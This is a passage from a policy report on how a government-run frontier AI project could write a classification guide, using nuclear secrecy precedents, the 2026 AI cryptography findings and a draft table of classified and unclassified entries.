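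The government argued that secrecy could extend even to facts from public sources if, drawn together, they would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also denied that all the facts were public. James Goodale, a lawyer who wrote about the press, explained in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. It only had to show that the article contained Restricted Data and that the publisher had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

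Morland and his editors replied that any diligent reader could find the same facts. They also wanted to show that secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. Under the First Amendment, courts almost never block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to a sworn statement from the physicist Hans Bethe that it described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.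 Unlike the Pentagon Papers, the article also fell under a specific statute.

His main argument was that a later court could correct a wrongful ban on publication, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that the article might help cause. The weakness of this "disparity of risk" argument is that it would justify suppressing almost any fact about nuclear weapons, however unlikely the fact is to help anyone. The decision should depend on how much the article would raise the probability of a catastrophe as well as on the catastrophe's size, and the experts disagreed about the probability.

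The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent, because it confirmed the secret. To win, the government had to say that Morland had found something real, and a statement from Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, made that more credible. Energy Department rules now forbid people with access to nuclear secrets to comment on such information in the press.

The ban lasted more than six months. Then other newspapers published the secret, and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The magazine printed the article in November 1979. Warren had expected the Supreme Court to hear the case, but no higher court decided whether the Act can constitutionally stop private people from publishing what they have worked out themselves. His preliminary order doesn't bind other courts, so a future publisher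 and a future government could each expect to win.

### What the nuclear boundary could hold

By the end of 1972, the AEC kept extensive secrecy only around nuclear weapons, the separation of uranium and lithium isotopes, and naval reactors, according to Quist. Today's regulation presumes much the same areas secret. In each, details can save a rival years of testing or expose a weakness in equipment still in use.

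The Energy Department said in the mid-1990s that it and its predecessors had released all basic nuclear science by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. Other secrets were harder to control because researchers abroad also knew them. When several countries hold the same secret, the most open of them can determine how much stays secret. Researchers abroad arrived at laser fusion on their own, and the United States never had a monopoly on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Before adopting its centrifuge guide in 1960, the AEC coordinated its policy with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1972 those countries asked for looser rules so that they could sell the technology, and the United States later relaxed some of its own.

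It is hard to tell how much secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb. Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. But a country also needs plutonium or enriched uranium and the plants to make it, and its government may lack the money or the wish to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the Manhattan Project, had also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so secrecy was incomplete. The count therefore supports the whole system of controls, of which secrecy is one part.

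The scarcity of nuclear material made the secrets easier to manage. Congress could name a physical material in its definition, and a leak did less damage because a reader of Morland's article still had no bomb fuel. It also helped that few people were building the technology. In the early years nearly everyone who could add to the secrets worked for the government or its contractors, so officials could train them and review their papers. The boundary was hardest to maintain where outsiders could do the work with their own equipment, as with laser fusion and SILEX.

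The default of secrecy caused problems even in this favourable case. In 1947 and 1948 AEC officials told classifiers not to release documents on radiation experiments on human beings, citing public relations and possible lawsuits. The regulation now forbids secrecy for such reasons, but under a default of secrecy an official can hide embarrassing information by doing nothing. Reviews were also slow to come. A letter accompanying the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993) called it the first fundamental review of nuclear weapons classification policy in over 45 years. The letter overlooked a detailed AEC study of 1966 and 1967, which left weapons policy unchanged.

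The National Academies advised the Department of Energy to build "high fences around narrow areas" and to require anyone who wants continued secrecy to justify it. That advice fits the record better than secrecy by default, because the secrets that lasted were narrow. A statute like the Atomic Energy Act can keep new ideas secret until an expert has reviewed them. Such a law, which some people have proposed for AI, would restrict far more people and protect far less if the technology depended on neither a scarce material nor a small group of builders.

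## Setting authority and scope for a national AI project's guide

A national AI project would be frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable AI systems, that the government runs, funds or directs. When the Manhattan Project's staff wrote their first guide, nearly all the important knowledge was inside their own organisation. Officials writing an AI guide would find most of the important knowledge in companies that had produced it with their own money.

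### What existed in December 2026

The United States had not announced a project of this kind by early December 2026. Its main policy on AI and national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum directs the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial and open-source AI quickly, and allows them to build their own. It also orders several agencies to partner with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from theft, for example by helping to vet staff and secure data centres.

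The published text neither requires a classification guide nor names an official to decide which facts about AI are secret. The White House ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex may contain such rules, but most people who build frontier models have no clearance and couldn't read them.

The memorandum mentions the Energy Department's Genesis Mission once, where it directs the energy secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security work. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for science, using federal data and the national laboratories' computers. The order requires the platform and outside collaborators to meet existing classification requirements, but it sets no new rules on which facts about AI are secret. Genesis is the closest thing to a national AI project, although its main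 purpose is to apply AI to science.

The Pentagon has at least tried to write a classification guide for language models. In February 2024, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led its generative AI task force, said his team had to finish the guide before its mission was complete, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. His officials were also helping an interagency group with guidelines for the rest of the government. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024. Outsiders can't readily tell whether the Pentagon issued the guide, because it keeps its guides from the public.

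Lugo's guide would in any case have addressed a different problem. He worried that a language model could combine harmless facts from maintenance manuals and other open sources to predict where a military unit would be. A guide on that subject would help people who use language models, but an engineer couldn't use it to find out whether a new training method is secret.

### Ways to reach what companies know

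Suppose the government starts a project called Alder on 1 March 2027 with a company called Marlow. In 2026, Marlow discovered a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. The method is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Marlow paid for the research with its own money and has kept the method private.

No official can classify Marlow's method yet, because the government doesn't own or control it and had no part in producing it. The government could try to gain control of the method in six ways, though not all would make it classified.

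| Route | What it could cover | What it would miss | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Work that Marlow does for Alder, and anything else it agrees to include | The method, if Marlow leaves it out | Marlow, by refusing the terms or bringing a contract claim |
| Acquisition | Whatever the government buys, including the method | The same method in a rival's hands | Marlow's owners, over the price or the government's power to force a sale |
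| Invention secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | Anything that nobody tries to patent | The applicant, by appealing to the commerce secretary or claiming compensation |
| Export controls | Transfers of technology to foreigners, including some inside the United States | Discussion among Americans, and most published information | Companies and researchers, especially on free-speech grounds |
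| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the signatories promise | Companies that don't sign | Nobody needs to, since a signatory can withdraw |
| New statute on the atomic model | All data on the subjects Congress names, whoever produces them | Work done abroad | Anyone the statute restricts, under the First Amendment |

A contract is the simplest way to put a company's private method under government secrecy, and the government can offer money, computing power or access to secret data in return. The government has less power to punish a company that refuses. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but those policies concern matters such as reliable access to AI and civil liberties, and a company doesn't violate them by refusing secrecy.

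Buying the method would give the government ownership. An ordinary licence might not be enough, because it could leave Marlow free to publish the method or license it to others. A forced purchase would probably need an act of Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without one. In 1984 the court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one.

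Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application for a year at a time, and renew the order. This power covers even wholly private inventions. In 1978 the government imposed an order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, then withdrew it within months after protests. Marlow can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. An order would also do little for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because companies protect these by keeping them private.

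Export controls can stop Marlow from giving the method to a foreign employee in California as well as to a laboratory abroad. They don't make the method classified, so two American engineers could still discuss it in a café. The government's experience with encryption in the 1990s suggests such controls are hard to sustain. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

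Voluntary agreements are faster. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which leaves it unclear what would happen to a company that broke it.

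The Atomic Energy Act already covers an AI system's output if it contains secret nuclear weapons data, but not the methods used to train the system. A new statute could cover those methods from the moment anyone thought of them. No other route would cover Marlow's method without Marlow's consent or a purchase, and the statute would also apply to every university and start-up. The *Progressive* case left open whether such a law can bar people from disclosing what they worked out for themselves.

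If companies are willing to take part in the project, officials could get most of what they need through contracts and by buying a few named methods, on terms that both sides have read. A dangerous discovery by a company without such a contract is harder to handle, and one such case arose in 2026.

### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with one of its models. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

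Later findings were more serious. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported that these private talks began in the summer, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

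The administration then asked the companies to pause. The NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Sources told Reuters that all three had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had been at a near standstill since November.

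On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic had shared the results privately earlier that month, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.

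Two days later the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in the move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

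On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement. According to Anthropic (2026), the companies had been testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and did not announce a pause.

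The government may go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report of 6 December, describes three proposals that the NSA has shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking findings.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

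Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Its account relies on two unnamed sources, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

#### What a guide would have settled

Between July and December, Anthropic published one set of findings, shared another privately before publishing it, and withheld the methods behind a third. Each choice may have been sensible, but its researchers had no public rule for deciding how to treat a new finding. With a guide, the companies and the government would have had answers to questions they instead settled case by case or left open.

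| Question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Is it secret that the weaknesses exist? | The NSA referred to them publicly on 2 December, and the companies confirmed them three days later |
| Is it secret which algorithms they affect? | The companies named standards that were safe but not the algorithms that were weak |
| Who may know the methods? | The companies restricted access, while the NSA considered a clearance rule |
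| When does the secrecy end? | Nobody announced a date or event |
| What may people say openly? | The government issued two statements on one day that seemed to point in different directions |
| Who decides? | The companies and the government consulted each other |

However, a list of answers isn't enough to classify information that the government didn't produce and doesn't own or control. As far as the public record shows, the companies' researchers found the weaknesses by testing their own models, so the government neither produced nor owned the results. Reporting a weakness to the NSA probably doesn't give the agency control of what the company already knows. The NSA could classify its own analysis, but the markings wouldn't bind an Anthropic researcher who had never seen that analysis.

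This could change if government cryptographers worked on the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted, or if the NSA paid for the team's research, because its new results could then meet the condition. The companies would need to know what day the guide began to apply, and to which results.

#### Whether to pause the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She does support careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and repair them. She argues that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have attacked it openly for decades, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded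 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian made the second point more bluntly, telling Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up most of the lead it was meant to protect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government on who should decide, saying encryption was a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

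The fear of theft is the best argument for a pause, since a spy can't steal a result that nobody has found. This argument holds only until the companies can protect the work, and it supports better security more than a long halt. The case for keeping the methods secret is stronger, and the need for secrecy would end once vulnerable systems had moved to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. A guide could keep the methods secret until the most important public systems had moved, and set a deadline for ending the secrecy in case some never did.

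### Who should sign

The president's choice of who runs Alder largely determines who can sign its guide, because the signer must be responsible for the project or its information.

In October 2026 Trump assigned a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to lead AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report incidents. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan. It could recommend a classification guide, but a single official would have to sign it.

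The NSA has the strongest technical claim to authority over the guide. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so its director might want to keep a weakness secret to exploit it, while banks and hospitals need to know about it to repair their systems. An official who oversees only the intelligence side of a project also has little reason to notice when secrecy slows the engineers.

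An Energy Department official would be a better choice if Alder trained its models at the national laboratories. The department runs Genesis, has its own classification office and is used to doing open science alongside secret work. But its habits come from nuclear weapons, where facts are secret by default, and the signer would have to avoid applying that default to AI. If the Defense Department ran the project, the signer should likewise be the official in charge of it, because someone who has to answer for missed deadlines will feel at least some of the harm each unnecessary secret does.

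Neither the energy secretary nor the NSA director has jurisdiction over both the NSA and the national laboratories. Before anyone drafts a shared guide, the president would have to make one official responsible for classifying the facts that all the participants use. NSPM-11 gives parallel tasks to the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director. That arrangement works for joint strategies, but it could lead the four officials to classify the same training method at different levels.

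### A core guide and its annexes

Suppose a second company, Tansy, and a national laboratory join Alder. All three will use the same test results and security rules, but each has its own software and data. A core guide could cover the shared facts, with one annex for each participant.

| Part | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core guide | Everyone in Alder | Facts about the project that all participants share |
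| Marlow annex | Marlow and the government staff who oversee it | Work that Marlow does for Alder |
| Tansy annex | Tansy and the government staff who oversee it | Work that Tansy does for Alder |
| Laboratory annex | The laboratory and visiting company staff | Work on the laboratory's computers and with its secret data |

Separate annexes would also protect the companies from each other. Even an entry that doesn't reveal Marlow's method could show Tansy's engineers where to look for it. A shared guide with every company's entries, though meant to keep secrets from foreign governments, would pass them to competitors.

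The companies' engineers should help draft their annexes, because they know the technology best, but a government official must sign each annex. The government would then attach the core guide and the right annex to each contract.

The scope paragraph needs narrow limits, such as "work done under an Alder contract, and information listed in an annex". An engineer could then check whether her task had an Alder contract number before opening the guide. The definition of the "AI technology stack" in NSPM-11 would be too broad, because it covers everything from chips and data-centre networks to models, security measures and finished applications. A guide with that scope would apply to Marlow's customer-service chatbot and to the cables in its data centre.

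### Knowledge older than the project

A start date helps engineers separate the project's secrets from what the companies already knew. If Alder's start date is 1 March 2027, the guide might treat several kinds of knowledge as follows.

| Knowledge | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A training method that a university published in 2025 | Open, although the fact that Alder uses it could be secret |
| Marlow's private method of 2026, which the government hasn't bought | Outside the guide; Marlow may use, sell or publish it within the ordinary law |
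| The same method after the government buys full ownership | The official may classify it if it meets the other conditions |
| An improvement that Marlow makes under its Alder contract | The guide applies |
| An improvement that Marlow makes with its own money in April 2027 | Outside the guide, unless it draws on Alder's secrets |
| The same improvement, found independently by a student | The guide doesn't bind the student |

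The fifth row would cause the most disputes. A Marlow engineer may work on Alder and a commercial model in the same week. If she has an idea that draws on both, Marlow will want to call it commercial and the government may want to call it Alder's.

The company and the government could limit such disputes by making a dated inventory before the project starts. Marlow would deposit a sealed copy of its code and research notes, and both sides would open the relevant part only if they disagreed about the origin of an idea. Defense contractors already do something similar when they list the technical data they developed at private expense, to limit the government's rights to use it. The inventory would miss an idea that an engineer had in February but never wrote down, but in most cases it would let both sides argue from documents rather than memory.

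Marlow would have a reason to put as much as possible into the inventory, including half-formed ideas that it expected Alder to pay for. The government could refuse a bare list of topics and ask for notes and code that show the work was under way.

### People who already know

The government can collect documents more easily than knowledge. Suppose 80 people know Marlow's method when the government buys it. Fifty are American employees, 18 are foreign employees and 12 have left the company.

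The 50 can apply for clearances, though the checks take time and some applicants may fail. Foreign citizens normally can't get a clearance, but in rare cases the government grants them limited access to information up to Secret. The 12 former employees may work for Marlow's rivals, and they haven't promised the government secrecy. If the official classified the method on the day of purchase, no ordinary arrangement for protecting it would cover 30 of the 80 people who know it.

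Reuters reported the same problem in cryptography, where one source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to see it. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff.

The official can't waive the clearance requirement by writing an exception into the guide, but she can choose when to classify the method. Marlow and the government could first bind the staff by private confidentiality agreements, put the 50 through clearance and find other work for those who fail. She would then classify the method on a date everybody knew in advance. If too many people outside the project knew the method by then, she should leave it unclassified and protect only the improvements made under Alder.

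Before they joined, employees would need to know what would happen to their existing knowledge. An engineer who feared the government might classify her life's work would have a strong reason to leave before 1 March, and she would take the method with her.

### Allied partners

In the cryptography case, the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre also said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, separate from those in Anthropic's published lattice research. Partners will face questions from their own press and public, so the guide should give them wording approved for public use as well as rules on what information they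 may receive.

Alder would have to decide how much access allies would have before it chose its staff. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. If Google joined and the drafters barred foreign nationals from every classified entry by default, many of the laboratory's researchers couldn't read their own project's results. Marking selected entries as releasable to Britain would avoid this, but only if British officials agreed to protect them the same way. Britain may also contribute its own secrets, which American officials would have to protect as foreign government information.

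The president would have to decide how much access each ally should get, since that is a foreign policy question. The guide's signer can then mark the entries to match that decision.

### Fundamental research

Universities would want to know whether joining Alder, or merely accepting its money, would limit what they could publish. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, gives them some protection. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government is to use classification. It may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute provides for it.

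The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the policy remained in force, and the Defense Department restated it in 2010. NSPM-11 revokes President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI but doesn't mention Reagan's directive.

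The directive would normally cover a mathematician who uses a public grant to study why neural networks learn. It would not cover Marlow's private training method, which is proprietary. The cryptography findings are harder to place. Mathematicians usually publish weaknesses in ciphers, but these came from companies that tested their own products and withheld the methods. As far as is known, the companies did the work without federal grants, so the directive offers them little protection from the proposed clearance rule. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used such rules to restrict theoretical science.

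Reagan's directive doesn't stop officials from classifying a university's results, so an exemption in Alder's guide should specify when they may do it. The directive requires each agency to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant. Alder could record that decision in the grant. A professor whose grant was listed as fundamental could publish without asking permission and hire students from any country. If her work later became dangerous, an official would have to formally classify specific results, and until then could only ask her to wait.

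## Drafting the entries of a national AI project's guide

Suppose the president has made one official responsible for classifying the facts that all of Alder's participants share. Her staff must draft the core guide before the project starts on 1 March 2027. The 15 entries below are illustrations written for this report, and no agency has issued or approved them. A real guide would have many more entries, and a Defense Department guide would also need statements of value and damage under each classified entry.

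| | Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | What people may say openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's existence, purpose and participating organisations | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| 2 | Weights of a frontier model trained only on unclassified data | Secret | 1.4(e), (g) | When the public can download a model that does as well on the annex's tests, or three years after training ends | Alder trains large AI models |
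| 3 | Weights of any model trained on Confidential or Secret data, but no Top Secret data | Secret | 1.4(e), (g) | The latest date on any of its training data | Some Alder models learn from government data |
| 4 | Weights of any model trained on Top Secret data | Top Secret | 1.4(e), (g) | The latest date on any of its training data | As row 3 |
| 5 | How an algorithmic insight listed in an annex works | Secret | 1.4(e) | When someone independent of Alder publishes it, or 18 months after listing | Alder studies ways to train models with less computing power |
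| 6 | A listed recipe for choosing, filtering or generating training data | Secret | 1.4(e) | As row 5 | Alder filters its training data |
| 7 | Location and total power supply of a large computing site | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| 8 | Computing power used for one training run | Confidential | 1.4(e) | One year after the run ends | Alder trains models at its announced sites |
| 9 | Scores on general capability tests, including pretraining loss | Unclassified | | | All of it |
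| 10 | That a model has a dangerous capability, without instructions for using it | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| 11 | Prompts, steps or results that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon | Secret | 1.4(h) | 1 March 2052 | The model gave testers significant help with a biological task |
| 12 | A method that still defeats a model's safeguards | Secret | 1.4(g) | 30 days after the repair, or one year after discovery | Testers got round the safeguards, and engineers are working on a repair |
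| 13 | What happened in a safety failure, its cause and its harm, apart from details in rows 11, 12 and 14 | Unclassified | | | All of it |
| 14 | An unrepaired gap in the security of the weights or a site | Secret | 1.4(g) | As row 12 | Alder tests its security regularly |
| 15 | Output of a model trained only on unclassified data, if it contains nothing classified in another row or guide | Unclassified | | | All of it |

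If the table gives both an event and a time limit, secrecy ends at whichever comes first. Even unclassified facts need a review before publication. No row names a secret, so the core guide can itself be unclassified. The annexes must identify particular insights, so they would be Secret.

### Weights and insights

The entry for weights is easier to write than the one for algorithmic insights. Weights are a file, so an engineer knows when she is handling them, and Alder can keep them on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why insights are different. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, draws on the views of 20 experts in AI and security.

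An insight gets copied into code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable insights are very short. The experts thought that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have revealed the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models. Six of the 44 methods of theft in the RAND report were added to cover insights, including getting an employee to reveal information in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

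A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model that day. Stealing an insight can help the thief improve every later model, but only with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. The thief can also learn some of the insights that went into a model from its weights.

Row 2 sets frontier weights at Secret instead of Top Secret because stealing them would usually save a rival only months, if the 90-day estimate of China's lag is about right. If one Alder model could do something far more damaging, such as break widely used encryption, the official could add a Top Secret row for that model.

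The main danger in row 5 is a loose definition of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately define them broadly and leave each organisation to decide which ones to protect. Their examples include adding "let's think step by step" to a question, which improves some models' answers. Drafters who copied that definition into the guide would classify a phrase that anyone might type.

Row 5 therefore covers only insights the official has listed by code name in a company's annex. Before listing one, she should ask how much computing power it saves, how many people must know it, whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour, and which rivals have enough chips to use it.

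She also has to consider how soon others will find it. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a small company matched a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $500,000. If a small company can find gains of that size, Alder can't assume that its own will stay unique for long. A developer that publicises the size of a gain, as Magic did, also shows rivals that the gain is possible.

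### How many months an insight is worth

The 18 months in row 5 is far shorter than the ten years officials usually choose, because AI developers keep learning to do the same work with less computing power. According to the RAND report, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Suppose an insight lets Alder train a model with a quarter of the computing power that a rival needs. The rival never learns the insight but improves its other methods at the usual pace. After eight months it needs half as much computing power as before, and after 16 months a quarter, which is what Alder needed at the start. For an insight that cuts computing needs k-fold:

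**Head start in months = 8 × log₂(k)**

Here log₂(k) is the number of halvings in a k-fold cut. A fourfold cut is two halvings, so it is worth 16 months. Marlow's method, which saves half, is worth eight months.

Most newer estimates of the pace are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that computing needs fall tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes gains from the later stages of training. The table shows what different rates would mean for Alder.

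| Yearly fall in computing needs | Halving time | Worth of a twofold gain | Worth of a fourfold gain | Worth of a tenfold gain | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI's low end) | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months | 32-fold |
| 2.8-fold (RAND report) | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months | 180-fold |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 100,000-fold |
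| 50-fold (Epoch AI's high end) | 2.1 months | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months | 300 million-fold |

Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold yearly improvement. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling prices of open models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about ninefold for the most efficient developers. The highest estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is of how fast developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached. Alder's rivals are in that position, so the official shouldn't dismiss the figure just because it is the highest.

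The right-hand column shows why a review every five years is too slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If computing needs fell 180-fold over five years, the same model would need about 55 chips in 2027. The 300 million figure is hard to believe, which suggests nobody should project the fastest rates that far ahead.

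The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The rival's supply of chips stays the same.** The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a rival's supply grew that fast while its methods improved at the RAND report's pace, it would make up a fourfold gap in about six months. Export controls might slow it down.
- **The gain is the same for small and large models.** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In one of its comparisons, according to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. In the formula, the first figure is worth 21 months and the second 38.
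- **Past rates continue.** Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI may simply have released two years of delayed research at once. The figure doesn't translate into a halving time anyway, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing power.
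- **The insight only saves computing power.** The formula can't value a method that lets models do something new.

The formula measures how far disclosure would move a rival forward, not how long the secret will last. If nobody else has found Alder's fourfold gain after 16 months, a rival that learned it might still cut its needs a further fourfold. But by then the rival can reach Alder's original results without it, and newer methods may have made the insight useless. So shortly before the 18 months end, the official should compare the insight with the best published methods and extend the secrecy only if it still offers a substantial gain.

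Every insight gets the same 18 months because a date calculated from the formula would reveal the size of the gain. Anyone who knew the formula and saw a 16-month date on a document could work out that the insight gave a fourfold gain.

The official should review the annexes every six months. In that time, computing needs fall by a factor of about 1.7 at the RAND report's pace and 3.2 by Epoch AI's best guess. She should also move interim decisions into the guide within a month. The Department of Defense allows a year, by which time Marlow's method could have lost its value.

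The definition of independent publication must ensure that a leak does not automatically end the secrecy. A paper should count only if its author had no access to Alder's information and it explains enough for a competent engineer to reproduce the method. Engineers would disagree about whether a paper meets these conditions, so one office should decide within 30 days of anyone reporting it, and tell everyone who uses the annex what it decided.

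Based on these estimates, the official may also decide not to list Marlow's method at all. Epoch AI's best guess is that the method is worth about four months, and security clearances for the 50 American employees who know it could take longer.

### Data, sites and scores

Row 6 protects recipes for training data as strongly as other insights, because better data seems to explain much of the progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and used fairly easy tests, so the split may differ for frontier models.

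Large computing sites are hard to hide. Neighbours see the construction, the local utility has to supply the power, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. The location, row 7, is therefore Unclassified. Thousands of builders and suppliers would have to keep it secret, and anyone with a satellite image could still discover it.

Row 8 is a closer decision. Someone who knew a model's test scores and the computing power used to train it could work out how efficient Alder's methods were. The draft keeps the computing power secret so that Alder can publish the scores. This protection is only partial, since an outsider could multiply a site's power supply by the months it had been running to get an upper limit on the computing power. That is one reason for the low level and the one-year date.

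Alder should publish its pretraining loss scores because other developers have begun to share theirs and may need the scores to agree on limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before engineers train it to be an assistant. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

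A rival can learn something from such curves. The forum user gw compared the bend in OpenAI's curve with public remarks by its staff and inferred what had gone wrong and right in its research. Those inferences describe the company's progress but don't include a method that a rival could copy.

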